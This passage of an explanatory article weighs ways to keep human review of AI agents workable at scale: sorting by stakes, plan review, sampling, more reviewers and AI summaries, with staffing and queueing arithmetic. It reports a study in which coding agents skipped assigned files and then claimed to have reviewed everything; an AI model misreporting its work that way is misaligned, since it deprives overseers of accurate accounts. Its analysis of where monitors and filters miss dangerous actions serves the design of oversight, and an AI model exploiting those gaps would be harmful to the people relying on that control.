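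Businesses that use agents still rely heavily on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68 per cent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74 per cent relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

### Five ways to reduce the load

Several remedies would reduce the work or spread it over more people, but each creates a new way for mistakes to get through. The staffing figures are for the original 1,000 requests an hour.

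| Remedy | Reviewers needed | New point of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Sort by stakes | 1, if one request in 100 is serious | The filter takes a dangerous action for a minor one |
| Review plans | About 8, if a plan covers 20 actions and takes 10 minutes | The agent departs from the plan |
| Check a sample afterwards | 1, for one action in 100 | A single disaster falls outside the sample |
| Add reviewers | 83 or more | Reviewers disagree, and requests come in bursts |
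| Have AI summarise each request | About 17, at one minute each | The reviewer cannot check the summary |

Sorting decisions by stakes has the best support. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends sending people only actions that are irreversible, novel or high-impact, or that the system is unsure about. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment where selective escalation caught about 15 per cent more misbehaviour than blanket oversight, at the same false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Someone still has to decide what counts as serious, and Turan's personas disagreed considerably about that. The filter also has to recognise a serious action before it runs because, as *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out, a person who arrives after the important change has happened is not a meaningful control.

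Reviewing plans lets people look for errors near the start of a run, where many begin. Wang and colleagues had an AI model trace the causes of 95 failed runs by teams of agents. In the typical question-answering run, the first fault appeared less than a fifth of the way through. But only 24 of the 95 faults arose while agents were planning, compared with 34 while they were carrying out steps, so a review of the plan would have come too early to catch many of them. A reviewer may also be unable to tell that a plan rests on a false assumption. The AI model judged that human review could have caught 31 of the failures, and that an independent AI judge that read the evidence the agents had overlooked could have caught 70. Nobody reran the tasks to check this. A company could require fresh approval whenever an agent departs from its plan, but it would then need a reliable way to detect departures.

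Sampling is good at finding mistakes that keep happening. If reviewers check one action in 20 and recognise any error they see, the chance that they find an error that occurs k times is

1 − 0.95ᵏ

Reviewers who check a random 5 per cent of an agent's completed actions have about an even chance of finding an error that has happened 14 times, and a 90 per cent chance after 45 times. For an error that happens once, the chance is 5 per cent, and the review comes too late to prevent it. A bank could use sampling to discover that an agent often misfiles receipts, but should not rely on it to stop the agent from emptying an account.

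Adding reviewers is the only remedy that keeps a person's full attention on every action, but it may take far more than 83 people. If each reviewer could do only 25 good reviews a day, the 8,000 requests of an eight-hour day would need 320 reviewers. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) proposes finding the real limit from an organisation's own records. Managers would compare each day's workload with the number of wrong approvals and later reversals, then cap the workload below the point where errors start to rise. When requests exceed the reviewers' capacity, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* would have the company slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more people. This small-scale pacing will work only as long as managers resist raising the cap when agents are idle.

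AI assistants that summarise requests can make the average review shorter and still make everyone wait longer. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows how this can happen when the reviewer misses an occasional AI error and it comes back later as extra work. For one reviewer and requests that arrive at random, a standard formula gives the average wait:

wait = a × s / (2 × (1 − u))

Here a is the number of requests per minute, s is the average of the squared review times, and u is the share of the time the reviewer is busy. With ten requests an hour that take exactly five minutes each, the average wait is 12.5 minutes. Suppose AI summaries cut the review time to three minutes for 95 per cent of requests, but the other 5 per cent take 40 minutes because someone has to repair a mistake. The average review time falls to 4.85 minutes, but the average wait rises to more than 38 minutes because other requests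 wait behind the long repairs.

A summary may also leave out something the reviewer needs to know. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which coding agents skipped files they had been asked to review in 68 per cent of runs. In 80 per cent of those runs, the agents claimed to have reviewed everything or did not mention skipping any files. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* similarly argues that a reviewer who sees only a risk score has to repeat the investigation or take the score on trust. It is more useful to give the reviewer a fact they can confirm in seconds, such as a log entry showing that the agent wrote to a folder it was not allowed to access.

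Companies will probably combine these remedies, for instance by sorting requests by stakes and checking a sample of those the filter let through to see what it tends to miss. But if the same AI model sorts the requests and writes the summaries, it could miss the same problem in both tasks.

### What scale rules out

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's staff could not keep up with requests from the cars, but the company was still able to pause its service in the area and direct the fleet to pull over and park. One such decision covers any number of cars. The remote staff have little authority even when there are few requests, because they only give advice, which the car can use or reject.

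People therefore can't approve every action when there are too many agents, but they can still have authority over them. They can choose what the filter escalates, inspect what it let through, and stop a whole group of agents at once. They can also decide how many agents to run, so a company that wants a person to approve everything can keep the number low enough to allow it. Ten reviewers who take five minutes over each request can handle 120 an hour. If each agent makes one request an hour, that is enough for 120 agents when every request needs approval, 400 when three in ten do, and 12,000 when one in a hundred does.

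Review is difficult when a large share of the decisions are serious, as in medicine or policing. Sorting decisions by stakes then saves reviewers little time, and reviewers who check only a sample find mistakes after someone has been harmed. A hospital with 1,000 serious decisions an hour would have to pay for enough clinicians to review them, give the AI system fewer decisions, or accept that the system will make most of them on its own.
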